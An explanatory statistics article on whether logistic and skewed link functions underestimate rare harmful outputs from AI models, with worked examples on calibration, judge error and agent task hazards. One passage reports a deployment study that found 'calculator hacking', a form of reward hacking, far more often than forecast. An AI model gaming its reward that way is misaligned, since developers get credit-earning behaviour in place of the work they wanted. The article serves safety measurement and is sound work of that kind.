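# Skewed link functions for rare binary outcomes, and whether logistic models understate the rate of rare harmful outputs from AI models

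## What is a link function, and which tail is in question?

A link function is the part of a regression model that connects a probability to a weighted sum of predictors. Statisticians use one whenever the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether two countries go to war. The usual choice is the logit, which gives logistic regression. The logit treats the two outcomes symmetrically, and some statisticians think this makes it a poor fit for rare outcomes. LibreTexts' *Modeling with Other Links*, a teaching text, advises that with rare-events data "you may not want to use a symmetric link function". Harmful answers from AI language models are rare outcomes, so if logistic regression underestimates their rate, safety estimates that rely on it will be too optimistic.

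Suppose a model answers a million queries a day, and each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Over time, about 37% of days have no harmful answer, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures in a footnote but treats the expected count as the chance of at least one, which would make a harmful answer certain every day. That approximation works only when the expected count is far below one. If the true rate is instead three in a million, the expected count triples, while the chance of at least one rises from 63% to 95%.

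An ordinary test is too small to distinguish a rate of one in a million from three in a million. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If many tests of 1,000 queries were run, about one in a thousand would turn up a harmful answer at the lower rate, and about three in a thousand at the higher. For this reason, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events unseen in development to become prominent in deployment. Estimating the rate of such events before deployment requires extrapolation.

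### From predictors to a probability

Write Y = 1 if an answer is harmful and Y = 0 if it is not, and let p be the probability that Y = 1. An analyst who knows something about each case (the topic of the query, say, or a classifier's score for the answer) combines these predictors into a linear predictor, η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …. The trouble is that η can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. The link function maps p to η, and its inverse maps η back to p. Rodríguez, in *Logit Models for Binary Data*, a chapter of a Princeton statistics course, builds the logit in two steps: take the odds, p/(1−p), then take their logarithm. So

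η = log(p/(1−p)), and in reverse p = e^η/(1 + e^η).

In the chapter's data, from a 1975 survey in Fiji, 507 of 1,607 women used contraception, which gives a probability of 0.316, odds of 0.461 and a logit of −0.775. A probability of one in a million has a logit of about −13.8. Equal steps in η produce unequal steps in p. Adding 0.4 to η raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, from 0.95 to only 0.97, and from one in a million to about 1.5 in a million. When p is near zero, predictors have multiplicative effects under the logit link, and each extra unit of η multiplies p by roughly 2.7.

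Rodríguez points out in *Other Choices of Link* that any one-to-one, continuous and differentiable function from probabilities to the entire real number line can replace the logit. The same chapter explains the choice by giving each case a hidden quantity, equal to η plus random noise, and the event happens when this quantity passes zero. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of a country's propensity to go to war. Noise with the symmetric logistic distribution yields the logit, and skewed noise yields a skewed link such as the complementary log-log. When η is far below zero, p is the chance that the noise is unusually large and positive, so choosing a link means assuming how often such noise occurs.

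Data are seldom enough to confirm or reject that assumption. Rodríguez notes that the complementary log-log is close to the logit when p is small, and that telling the links apart takes extremely large samples. The choice of link can still change an estimate. LibreTexts fits three links to one set of coin tosses in which the chance of heads rises with the trial number. For the first coin, whose true chance of heads was 0.150, the logit gives 0.095, the complementary log-log 0.122, and its mirror image, the log-log, about 0.050. This shows how much the estimates can differ at the edge of the data, but one dataset with a true value of 15% is weak evidence for any rule about one in a million.

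Whatever the link, the coefficients are usually estimated by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of coefficients, the model assigns a probability p to each case. The log-likelihood is the sum of log(p) over the cases where the event happened and log(1−p) over those where it did not, and the software searches for the coefficients that maximize this sum. Rodríguez, in *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, describes the search as a series of weighted regressions, each starting from the last one's answer. With a logit link and a constant term β₀, the fitted probabilities add up exactly to the number of events in the data, because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β₀ is the sum of Y − p over all cases, which must be zero at the maximum. A logit model with the wrong curve therefore still reproduces the overall event rate in its own sample. Its errors appear in the probabilities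 it assigns to individual cases and in its predictions for a different population.

### What it means for a probability to be right

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% band, or 53%, so those forecasts were too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, and checking forecasts of one in a million the same way would take many millions of cases.

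Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration for medical risk models. The weakest requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate, which a logit model achieves automatically on the data it was fitted to. The second also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. The third is the definition above. The fourth, which they call utopian, requires the right probability for every combination of predictors. Even a model that passes the rain-forecast test can be wrong about individual cases, because cases with the same predicted probability may have different true probabilities that only need to average out to the prediction (*Random Forest Calibration*, 2025). For example, a monitor that assigns 1% to every answer in a batch is calibrated on that batch if half the answers have a true probability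 of 2% and the other half 0%.

### Three things called the tail

Writers on rare harm use "the tail" for at least three different things, and data that bear on one may be useless for another.

In the statistical literature on skewed links, the tail is the lower end of a response curve, where η is strongly negative and p is close to zero. Studying it requires yes/no outcomes recorded with their predictors, and enough cases at low η to include some events. If p is around 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 labelled cases yield about one event.

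People who run automated monitors are more likely to use "tail" to mean the outputs with the highest scores. A classifier scores each output for signs of harm. An analyst then often fits a logistic curve to turn the scores into probabilities, which is called logistic calibration or Platt scaling. Harm can be rare overall and still common among the top scores, so p in this tail may be anywhere up to one. The relevant evidence is monitoring data, meaning labeled outputs from real use that someone has scored or sampled for review.

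A made-up example shows why the top scores and the low end of the curve need separate checks. Suppose that, out of a million outputs, the 100 with the highest scores each have a 30% chance of being harmful, which gives 30 expected cases. If the fitted curve puts the chance for each of the other 999,900 at one in 100,000, they add about 10 more, for a total of 40. But if their true chance is one in 10,000, they add about 100 and the total is 130, even though every estimate among the top scores was correct.

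The third tail consists of the queries most likely to produce a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows that behaviour. A model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so a query that the model refuses nearly every time can still have an elicitation probability above zero. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, and for a deployment of 100,000 queries Jones and colleagues look at the top 0.001%. Measuring this tail requires a sample of queries and either many answers to each or a more efficient way to compute the same probabilities. It doesn't require predictors or a link function. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples, provides tools for forecasting this tail and the distributions behind some skewed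 links. But a good forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries is not evidence about the shape of a regression curve near zero.

### One query, or all of them

An elicitation probability describes one query. The population rate is the average elicitation probability over a distribution of queries. That distribution has to be stated because a model's rate on ordinary traffic differs from its rate on queries that testers wrote to provoke harm. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasings of a single request could shift its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude.

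Two populations of queries can have the same average rate of harmful answers but different risks when a query is repeated. In one imaginary population, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In another, one query in a million always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. A million fresh random queries give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in both populations. But if you pick one query at random and ask it a million times, that chance is 63% in the first population and one in a million in the second. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat the general case by giving the probabilities a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The risk under repetition then depends on the shape of that distribution as well as its mean.

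Developers can also estimate a population rate by counting, without a regression. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments. For GPT-5.4, their worst miss was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what the developer wanted). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21 even though it used no link function. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

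### Biased against what, where and why

An estimator is biased if, over repeated samples, its average misses the truth. To say that logistic models understate rare harm is therefore to leave a good deal open. Biased relative to what truth: the elicitation probability of a particular query, the curve at a given value of η, or a population rate? In which tail? And from which cause? There are five candidates for the cause:

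- Wrong link: the analyst fits a logit although the true response curve has another shape, an error known as link misspecification.
- Few events: even under the right link, King and Zeng show, logistic regression tends to give rare events probabilities that are too small, and the shortfall can matter with thousands of observations.
- Selective sampling: whoever collects the data picks cases for their outcome or their likely harm, as with red-team data from deliberate attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so the share of events no longer matches real use.
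- Variation between queries: the analyst treats queries with very different elicitation probabilities as if they all had the same one.
- Wrong labels: the judge, meaning the person, classifier or language model that marks outputs as harmful or harmless, makes mistakes.

These do not all lower the estimated rate, and labelling error can raise it greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the reported rate. If θ is the true rate, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity (the share of true positives it catches) and q₀ is its specificity (the share of true negatives it clears), the judge reports positives at a rate of θq₁ + (1−θ)(1−q₀). If the true rate is one in a million and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and clears 99.9% of harmless ones, the reported rate is about 1,001 in a million, nearly all of it false alarms.

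*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a set of human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. At such low rates, the correction is sensitive to small mistakes: an error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimate of the judge's specificity moves the corrected rate by more than 100 in a million. Changing the link function does not solve this problem, because even the right curve would still be fitted to data that include the judge's false alarms.

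## How do skewed links differ from the logit when the outcome is rare?

When every probability in a dataset is small, the logit and the best-known skewed link, the complementary log-log (cloglog), give nearly the same estimates. Their estimates differ when an analyst fits a curve to fairly common outcomes and then extends it to rare ones. Other skewed links differ much more from the logit, some giving higher probabilities and some lower. An analyst who knows only that the true curve is skewed therefore can't tell whether a logistic estimate is too low.

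### One threshold, several kinds of noise

Each link follows from the threshold model, in which an event happens when η plus random noise, U, is above zero. Write F(u) for the chance that the noise is at most u. Then

p = P(U > −η) = 1 − F(−η),

and each choice of F produces a link.

With logistic noise, F(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so p = 1 − 1/(1 + e^η) = e^η/(1 + e^η), which is the logit link. With standard normal noise, p = Φ(η), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. This is the probit link. Both kinds of noise are symmetric around zero, so swapping which outcome is labeled 1 only changes the sign of η.

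The Gumbel distribution is lopsided, with a long tail to the right. Rodríguez puts its median at 0.367 and its quartiles at −0.327 and 1.246, so the upper quartile lies further from the median than the lower one does. Its formula is F(u) = exp(−e^(−u)), which gives

p = 1 − exp(−e^η), or η = log(−log(1−p)).

Gumbel noise, whose long tail points right, gives the cloglog link. If the noise is instead the negative of a Gumbel variable, the long tail points left. The event then happens when the Gumbel variable is below η, so p = exp(−e^(−η)), which is the log-log link.

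The generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution adds a shape parameter, ξ, to the Gumbel: F(u) = exp(−(1 + ξu)^(−1/ξ)), with the bracket set to zero when it would be negative. Wang and Dey (2010), in *Generalized Extreme Value Regression for Binary Response Data*, proposed it as a source of links for binary outcomes. The threshold model turns it into

p = 1 − exp(−(1 − ξη)^(−1/ξ)).

As ξ approaches zero, (1 − ξη)^(−1/ξ) approaches e^η, so the cloglog is the member of this family at ξ = 0.

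In extreme value theory, the GEV distribution is the limiting form for the largest of many independent draws, after suitable rescaling. It would be a natural choice of noise if each case were subject to many small disturbances and only the largest mattered. Disturbances with normal or exponential tails would then give ξ = 0, those with power-law tails a positive ξ, and those with a hard upper limit typically a negative ξ. Wang and Dey had a more practical reason for using it, which was that they wanted a link whose skewness could be estimated from the data, because the cloglog's is fixed.

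The word "extreme" describes the noise, and a rare outcome does not show that the noise has this form. An event is rare under any link if η is far enough below zero. Wang and Dey accept this. They generated unbalanced data from a symmetric probit curve, and they treat unequal numbers of ones and zeros as only an indicator of possible skewness.

### Mirror images under the same name

Authors sometimes use the same name for opposite curves. Wang and Dey give the cloglog as −log(−log p), which is the formula for the log-log. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because their fitted cloglog values are higher than the logit's at both ends of the data, as expected for a cloglog, while log-log values would be lower.

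Definitions of the GEV link conflict more seriously. *GEV-Canonical Regression for Accurate Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Agarwal, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2014) defines the cloglog in the standard way but uses a GEV link that is the mirror image of Wang and Dey's: p = exp(−(1 + ξη)^(−1/ξ)), which becomes the log-log as ξ approaches zero. *Skewed link regression models for imbalanced binary response* (Yin, Dey and colleagues, 2020), a paper on deaths among life insurance customers, writes the link the same way, and also wrongly lists the Gumbel among symmetric distributions. The same value of ξ therefore has different meanings in the two conventions. With ξ = 0.5 and η = −3, Wang and Dey's version gives a probability of 14.8%, while the mirror image gives exactly zero.

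The same reversal can happen in software even when nobody writes a wrong formula. Yee's *Complementary Log-log Link Function*, the manual page for an R package, warns that swapping the ones and zeros in the data and then requesting a cloglog in effect fits a log-log. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) notes that the same swap leaves the logit unchanged except for its sign. An analyst who codes harmless answers as 1 and harmful ones as 0 can therefore ignore the coding under a logit but not under a skewed link.

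### How fast the probability falls

For η far below zero, expanding the logit and cloglog formulas in powers of e^η gives

logit: p ≈ e^η − e^(2η)

cloglog: p ≈ e^η − e^(2η)/2.

The two have the same leading term, and their relative difference is about p/2. That is one part in 200 when p is 1%, and one part in two million when p is one in a million. The other links behave quite differently.

| Link | Probability p | Behaviour when η is far below zero |
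|---|---|---|
| Logit | e^η/(1 + e^η) | p ≈ e^η |
| Cloglog | 1 − exp(−e^η) | p ≈ e^η |
| Probit | Φ(η) | falls roughly as exp(−η²/2) |
| Log-log | exp(−e^(−η)) | falls double-exponentially |
| GEV, ξ above 0 | 1 − exp(−(1 − ξη)^(−1/ξ)) | p ≈ (−ξη)^(−1/ξ), a power law |
| GEV, ξ below 0 | same formula | p = 0 once η is at or below 1/ξ |

Under a GEV link with ξ = 0.5, moving from η = −10 to η = −20 cuts the probability p from 2.7% to 0.8%, a factor of about 3.3. The same move under a logit cuts p by a factor of about 22,000. Under the log-log link, p falls even faster, from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at η = −3 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ at η = −4.

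A GEV link with negative ξ implies that the event cannot happen below a certain η. No number of harmless answers to queries in that region could prove the fitted model right, and a single harmful one would refute it. The boundary also complicates estimation because it moves with the model's parameters. Wang and Dey point out that the usual theory of maximum likelihood fails when ξ is below −0.5, which is one of their reasons for using Bayesian methods.

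These tails weaken a common argument for skewed links. Tasdan (2026), in *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions*, notes that a symmetric link assumes p approaches 0 and 1 at the same rate, and considers this inappropriate for markedly unbalanced data. Agarwal and colleagues likewise blame the symmetry of the logistic loss for the underestimation of rare classes. But if every case has a probability below 1%, the data never reach the part of the curve where p approaches 1, so its shape there doesn't affect the fit. Replacing the logit with a cloglog then gives almost the same probabilities. The fit depends on how fast p falls on the low side, and symmetric and skewed curves can both fall at almost any rate there.

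Wang and Dey find that a GEV distribution with location −0.356, scale 0.999 and ξ = −0.278 closely approximates the standard normal between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. It would therefore be hard to tell the two apart using data from the middle of the curve. Used as the noise in the threshold model, they give similar probabilities at η = −2, with 2.1% for the GEV and 2.3% for the probit. At η = −3, the GEV gives about 6 in 100,000 and the probit about 135 in 100,000. Below η = −3.24 the GEV probability is exactly zero, while the probit probability at that point is still about 60 in 100,000.

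### What the skewness number measures

Wang and Dey measure the GEV link's asymmetry with the formula 2exp(−(1+ξ)) − 1, which applies when ξ is above −1. The formula adapts a general measure of asymmetry, one minus twice the cumulative probability at a distribution's peak. That measure is zero for a symmetric distribution, because half the probability lies on each side of the peak.

The density of GEV noise peaks where (1 + ξu)^(−1/ξ) equals 1 + ξ, so the cumulative probability there is exp(−(1+ξ)). The response curve is the noise distribution reflected, so it is steepest where p = 1 − exp(−(1+ξ)). This measure of skewness is one minus twice that probability, so it depends only on where the curve is steepest. The logit is steepest at 50%, which gives a skewness of 0. The cloglog is steepest at 63%, which gives −0.264, and the GEV link with ξ = 0.5 is steepest at 78%, which gives −0.554.

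Wang and Dey's text gives skewness the opposite sign from their formula. It calls the link positively skewed when ξ is above log 2 − 1 (about −0.307), where the formula is negative. The formula describes the response curve, while the text's description fits the noise, whose long tail is on the opposite side. It therefore helps to check which of the two an author means by "positively skewed".

This skewness measure also doesn't capture the shape of the low tail. At ξ = −0.307, the GEV link has zero skewness by this measure, like the logit, but its probability reaches exactly zero at η = −3.26. A skewed link can have an exponential low tail like the logit's. Tasdan's skew-logit, which raises the logistic probability to a power σ, has a low tail of approximately e^(ση), and the coefficients can absorb the change of slope.

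### At least one event in n tries

There is a better argument for the cloglog than rarity, and it concerns how probabilities add up over repeated chances. Suppose that a case consists of n independent tries, each with probability p, and the analyst records only whether at least one event occurred. The chance of no event is (1−p)^n. Under the cloglog, 1 − p = exp(−e^η), so

(1−p)^n = exp(−n e^η) = exp(−e^(η + log n)).

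The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−e^(η + log n)). This is still the cloglog, with log n added to η and the other coefficients unchanged.

If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, η is about −13.8 under the cloglog link. For a million tries, we add the logarithm of a million, about 13.8, which brings η to zero and the chance of at least one harmful answer to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Direct calculation also gives 63%, but adding log n to a logit would give 50%. At a rate of three in a million, the cloglog correctly gives 95% and the adjusted logit only 75%. Adding log n to the logit works only while the chance of at least one harmful answer in the batch is small.

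Logit coefficients also depend on the unit of recording. If one type of query produces a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 and another type 3 times in 1,000, the odds ratio between them, which a logit coefficient measures, is 3.01. If the analyst instead records whether each batch of 1,000 queries contained any harmful answer, the two probabilities become 63% and 95%, and the odds ratio rises to 11.2. The corresponding quantity for the cloglog, log(1−p₁)/log(1−p₀), is 3.00 in both cases. If one team records harm per answer and another records it per day, they can compare cloglog coefficients directly, provided that the answers are independent and each day has the same number of them.

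The same link arises when events occur at a steady rate and the number of chances isn't a whole number. In *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure*, Meng, Max and Vaida (2026) start from Poisson counts, the standard model for independent events at a given rate. If the rate is λ and the exposure is h, which may be a time, a count or an area, then the chance of no event, 1−p, is e^(−hλ). Taking logs twice gives log(−log(1−p)) = log h + log λ, which is a cloglog with log h added. Meng and colleagues used this to study mild brain injuries in 10,948 American children. The records included whether a child had been injured but not whether the injury happened during sport. Because the values of −log(1−p) for sport and other activities add, differences in how much sport the children played were enough to estimate the two injury rates separately. The estimated injury rate per hour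 was 8.78 times as high during sport, with a 95% interval from 4.47 to 17.27.

That ratio depends on assuming 16 waking hours a day. Meng and colleagues prove that under the cloglog, changing the assumed hours rescales the ratio by a fixed formula and leaves the fit unchanged. With 24 hours instead of 16, the ratio would be about 12.7. The logit has no equivalent rule, and they justify using it here only as an approximation to the cloglog when probabilities are small.

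The same formula appears in other fields. *Generalised Linear Models for Dependent Binary Outcomes* (2019) derives it for a person at constant risk of infection. *Spatio-temporal point process intensity estimation using zero-deflated subsampling* (2024) derives it for lightning strikes on a map divided into cells, with the logarithm of cell size in place of log n. If the cells are small enough, each has only a small chance of a strike, and the choice between logit and cloglog no longer matters. Logistic regression then becomes equivalent to a Poisson model, according to *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025).

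The rule assumes that events are independent. Infections can violate this assumption by spreading within households, and the lightning paper advises against the cloglog method when strikes depart substantially from a Poisson pattern. For a language model, the rule holds for separately sampled answers to one fixed query, where p is that query's elicitation probability, and for fresh queries drawn at random, where p is the population rate. It fails if an analyst applies the population rate to repeated samples from one randomly chosen query.

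### Constant hazards in long tasks

An AI agent, a model that carries out work on its own over many steps, has many chances to fail during a long task. If its hazard λ, or risk of failing per unit of time, is constant, it completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). Its probability of failure, p, therefore satisfies log(−log(1−p)) = log λ + log t. This is a cloglog model in which log t has a coefficient of one.

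*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this model for data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a human takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) had fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of that time. Both models therefore use the same predictor, Ord's with a cloglog link and METR's with a logit, and Ord judged that they fitted about equally well overall.

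A logistic curve and a constant-hazard model predict different rates of rare failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. If its hazard were constant and gave 50% success at 59 minutes, it would fail one time in 1,000 on tasks of about 5 seconds. A logistic curve with a slope of one, which closely matches both of METR's figures, reaches that failure rate at about 3.5 seconds. In this comparison, the logistic curve predicts about 1.44 times as many failures on very short tasks as the constant hazard does.

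A logistic curve can also arise from constant hazards. If each task has a constant hazard and the hazards are exponentially distributed across tasks, the average success rate at length t is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the length with 50% success. This is a logistic curve in log t with a slope of one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows more generally that any such logistic curve with a slope of at most one is a mixture of constant-hazard curves. So even if a logit fits the overall data, each task could still follow a cloglog.

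Ord later concluded that hazards decline as a task goes on, after other analyses fitted a cloglog with a free slope on log t and found slopes below one. Zhao objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, and found a fitted slope of 0.53 in data simulated with constant hazards and varying difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish declining hazards from varying difficulty, because failures recur across runs when they come from the task's difficulty rather than bad luck.

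Zhao's experiments also count against the simplest constant-hazard model. In four preregistered experiments with two openly available reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. If the risk per step rises with the length of the task, adding log n to an estimate from short tasks underestimates the failure rate on long ones.

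### From common outcomes to rare ones

Links put η on different scales, so comparing them at the same value of η would be misleading. At η = 0, for example, the logit gives a probability of 50% and the cloglog gives 63%. It is fairer to make all the curves pass through the same two points and then compare them elsewhere.

Let η = β₀ + β₁x for a single predictor x, and let the true probability p be 50% at x = 0 and 5% at x = −1. These two points determine β₀ and β₁ for each link. Under the logit, the odds fall from 1 at x = 0 to 1/19 at x = −1, so each unit decrease in x divides the odds by 19. At x = −3, the odds are 1/6,859 and p is about 1.5 in 10,000. Under the cloglog, each unit decrease in x instead divides −log(1−p) by a constant factor. This quantity falls from 0.693 at x = 0 to 0.0513 at x = −1, so the factor is 13.5, and p is about 2.8 in 10,000 at x = −3.

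The table shows the expected events per million cases for six curves. The last column repeats the calculation for an outcome that is already rare at the start, with a probability of 1% at x = 0 and 0.1% at x = −1.

| Link | Fitted to 50% and 5%: at x = −2 | Fitted to 50% and 5%: at x = −3 | Fitted to 1% and 0.1%: at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEV, ξ = 0.5 | 17,000 | 8,500 | 178 |
| Cloglog | 3,790 | 281 | 9.91 |
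| Logit | 2,760 | 146 | 9.83 |
| Probit | 501 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Log-log | 2.4 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.18 |
| GEV, ξ = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At x = −3 in the first exercise, the GEV link with ξ = 0.5 gives about 0.85%, the probit gives 4 in 10 million and the log-log gives 5 × 10⁻²⁵, although they all agree at the two starting points. Swapping the ones and zeros by mistake produces an error as large as the gap between the cloglog and the log-log. Tasdan's skew-logit with σ = 2 would give about 17 events per million, a ninth of the logit's figure despite its exponential tail, because its curve bends differently as it falls toward zero.

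If a logit curve and a cloglog curve pass through the same two points, the logit always gives the smaller probability beyond the lower point. A theorem in *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (Tsubota and Beppu, 2025) explains why. The logit compares two probabilities by their odds ratio, and the cloglog compares them by the ratio of their values of −log(1−p). The theorem shows that, for any two different probabilities, the odds ratio is further from the plain ratio. Between 50% and 5%, for example, the plain ratio is 10, the cloglog's ratio is 13.5 and the odds ratio is 19. Near zero, odds and −log(1−p) are both approximately equal to p, so each further step of the same size divides the probability by about 19 under the logit and about 13.5 under the cloglog.

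The proof uses the Aranda-Ordaz family of links, η = log(((1−p)^(−λ) − 1)/λ), which runs from the cloglog as λ approaches 0 to the logit at λ = 1. When p is small, every link in the family gives p ≈ e^η. A link from this family can therefore fit the skewness of the common outcomes well and still impose an exponential low tail on the rare ones.

In the second exercise, the logit and cloglog give almost the same result. The odds ratio between 1% and 0.1% is 10.09, and the corresponding ratio for the cloglog is 10.05. Two more steps of the same size therefore give 9.83 events per million under the logit and 9.91 under the cloglog, a difference of about 1%. Someone with enough events at probabilities near 0.1% gains almost nothing by switching between these two links.

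The other links differ widely even there. The GEV curve with ξ = 0.5 gives 18 times as many events as the logit, and the probit gives about a fifth as many. When an analyst starts from rare outcomes, the choice between two links with the same low tail matters little, but an estimate that assumes an exponential tail can still be far off if the true curve's tail is heavier or lighter.

Whether the logit understates or overstates the rate depends on which curve is true. In the first exercise, at x = −3, the logit understates the rate by a factor of 1.9 if the true curve is a cloglog and by a factor of 58 if it is the GEV curve with ξ = 0.5. If the true curve is a probit, the logit overstates the rate by a factor of about 360. Real fits use many data points and won't pass exactly through two of them, so these factors illustrate how large the error could be but can't be used as corrections.

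Estimating ξ from the data does not remove the problem, since the estimate depends mostly on the region where both outcomes are common. Wang and Dey obtained ξ = 1.40 for company payments in which 71% of the outcomes were positive. That value might describe those payments well, but in the first exercise it would give a probability of 2.3% at x = −3 and still about 0.2% at x = −100. With ξ = 0.5, x would have to fall to about −311 before the probability reached one in a million, compared with −4.7 under the logit. If some types of query have rates near one in a million while others reach 50%, a curve with such a heavy tail can be right only if the predictor has an enormous range.

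A moderate number of labelled cases at low x can rule out the more extreme curves. Among 10,000 cases at x = −3 in the first exercise, the heavy-tailed GEV curve predicts about 85 events and the logit one or two. Choosing between the logit and the cloglog is harder. Even at x = −2, where events are more frequent, 10,000 cases would yield about 28 events under the logit and 38 under the cloglog, and each count would typically vary by five or six by chance.

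## Does logistic regression understate rare events even when the logit is correct?

Having few events biases the coefficients of a logistic regression, but it does not make the overall predicted rate too low. A fitted logit with a constant term reproduces the observed share of events, which in a random sample equals the true rate on average. The model can still assign the wrong probabilities to individual cases, and some popular corrections for rare events make the predicted total too high.

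### How few events lower the intercept

King and Zeng work out the bias for a logistic model with one predictor whose slope is known, so that only the intercept β₀ needs estimating. If p̄ is the average probability over n cases, the estimated intercept misses the true one, on average, by roughly

(p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄(1 − p̄)).

For rare events, p̄ − 0.5 is close to −0.5 and 1 − p̄ is close to 1, so the bias is about −1/(2k), where k = np̄ is the expected number of events. With ten expected events, the bias is about −0.05, which lowers the estimated odds by about 5%. With 100, it is about −0.005, which lowers them by about 0.5%. The bias is almost the same for ten expected events in a million cases as for ten in a thousand.

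King and Zeng conclude that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. An intercept that is too low on average isn't enough to establish this. With no predictors, the estimated probability is the number of events divided by n, which is unbiased. Its logarithm is still too low on average, because a shortfall lowers a logarithm by more than an equal excess raises it. For example, if samples yield 7 or 13 events equally often, the average count is 10, but the average logarithm corresponds to a count of 9.5. On the log-odds scale, the downward bias is about 1/(2k), where k is the expected number of events. Chance variation is much larger than this bias, since a count with an expected value of 10 typically varies by about 3, or 30%.

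### Why the fitted total matches the observed total

The match between fitted and observed totals depends on the link, as the score equations show. These set the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero. For any link, the derivative of one case's contribution with respect to p is (Y − p)/(p(1 − p)). To get the derivative with respect to a coefficient βⱼ, multiply by dp/dη, the rate at which p changes with the linear predictor, and by the predictor xⱼ. At the maximum,

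Σ (Y − p) × [dp/dη ÷ (p(1 − p))] × xⱼ = 0.

Under the logit, dp/dη equals p(1 − p), so the factor in square brackets is 1 and the equation for the constant term reduces to Σp = ΣY. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the fitted and observed totals also match within each category of a categorical predictor. If an analyst includes query topic as a categorical predictor, the fitted number of harmful answers equals the observed number for every topic.

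Other links leave a weight in the brackets, so in general the totals differ. For the cloglog, the weight is −log(1 − p)/p, which is 1.005 when p is 1% and 1.39 when p is 50%, so the mismatch is negligible if all the probabilities are small. Insurers care about the mismatch because their prices have to cover total losses. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, discusses how to remove it. The simplest way is to shift the intercept until the totals agree. Wüthrich proves that fitting all the coefficients with the totals constrained to agree is at least as precise in large samples.

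A logit matches the total number of events in the sample it was fitted to even when its curve is wrong, so a match is no evidence that the curve is right. The match is to that sample, so a model fitted to red-team data reproduces only the red-team rate.

### Where the errors go

If the total of the estimated probabilities is fixed, underestimating some means overestimating others. In simulations with 1,000 cases and about 28 events, King and Zeng found that the estimated intercept was too low and the estimated slope too high. They attribute the slope's bias partly to the constraint on the total.

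An idealised example shows how this can affect the probabilities. Let x have a standard normal distribution and a true slope of 1, and let events be so rare that p is proportional to e^x. Suppose also that there are enough non-events to determine the distribution of x almost perfectly. The events then have x-values centred on 1, and the estimated slope β̂ is their average x. Matching the total gives a fitted probability of (k/n) × exp(β̂x − β̂²/2). Over repeated samples with k events, β̂ has a variance of 1/k, and the average fitted probability divided by the true one is

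(1 + 1/k)^(−1/2) × exp((x − 1)²/(2(k + 1))).

With ten events, the average estimate is 4.7% too low at x = 1, where events are most concentrated, about right at x = 0 and x = 2, and 44% too high at x = −2. With 100 events, it is 0.5% too low at x = 1 and 4% too high at x = −2. So even when the logit is correct, logistic regression can overestimate the rate on average at the low end of the curve. Individual estimates there are also very noisy. With ten events, a slope error of one standard error makes the estimate at x = −2 too high by a factor of about 2.5 or too low by a factor of about 2.7.

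Adding predictors leads to overfitting, in which the model mistakes chance patterns for real ones. In *Firth’s logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) simulated 45 scenarios with ten predictors and 1,000 datasets each. They measured the calibration slope, which is below 1 when a model's predictions are too extreme. With 3,000 cases, about 30 events and moderate effects, ordinary logistic regression had an average slope of 0.51, so a difference of 1 in the predicted log-odds corresponded to a true difference of only about 0.5.

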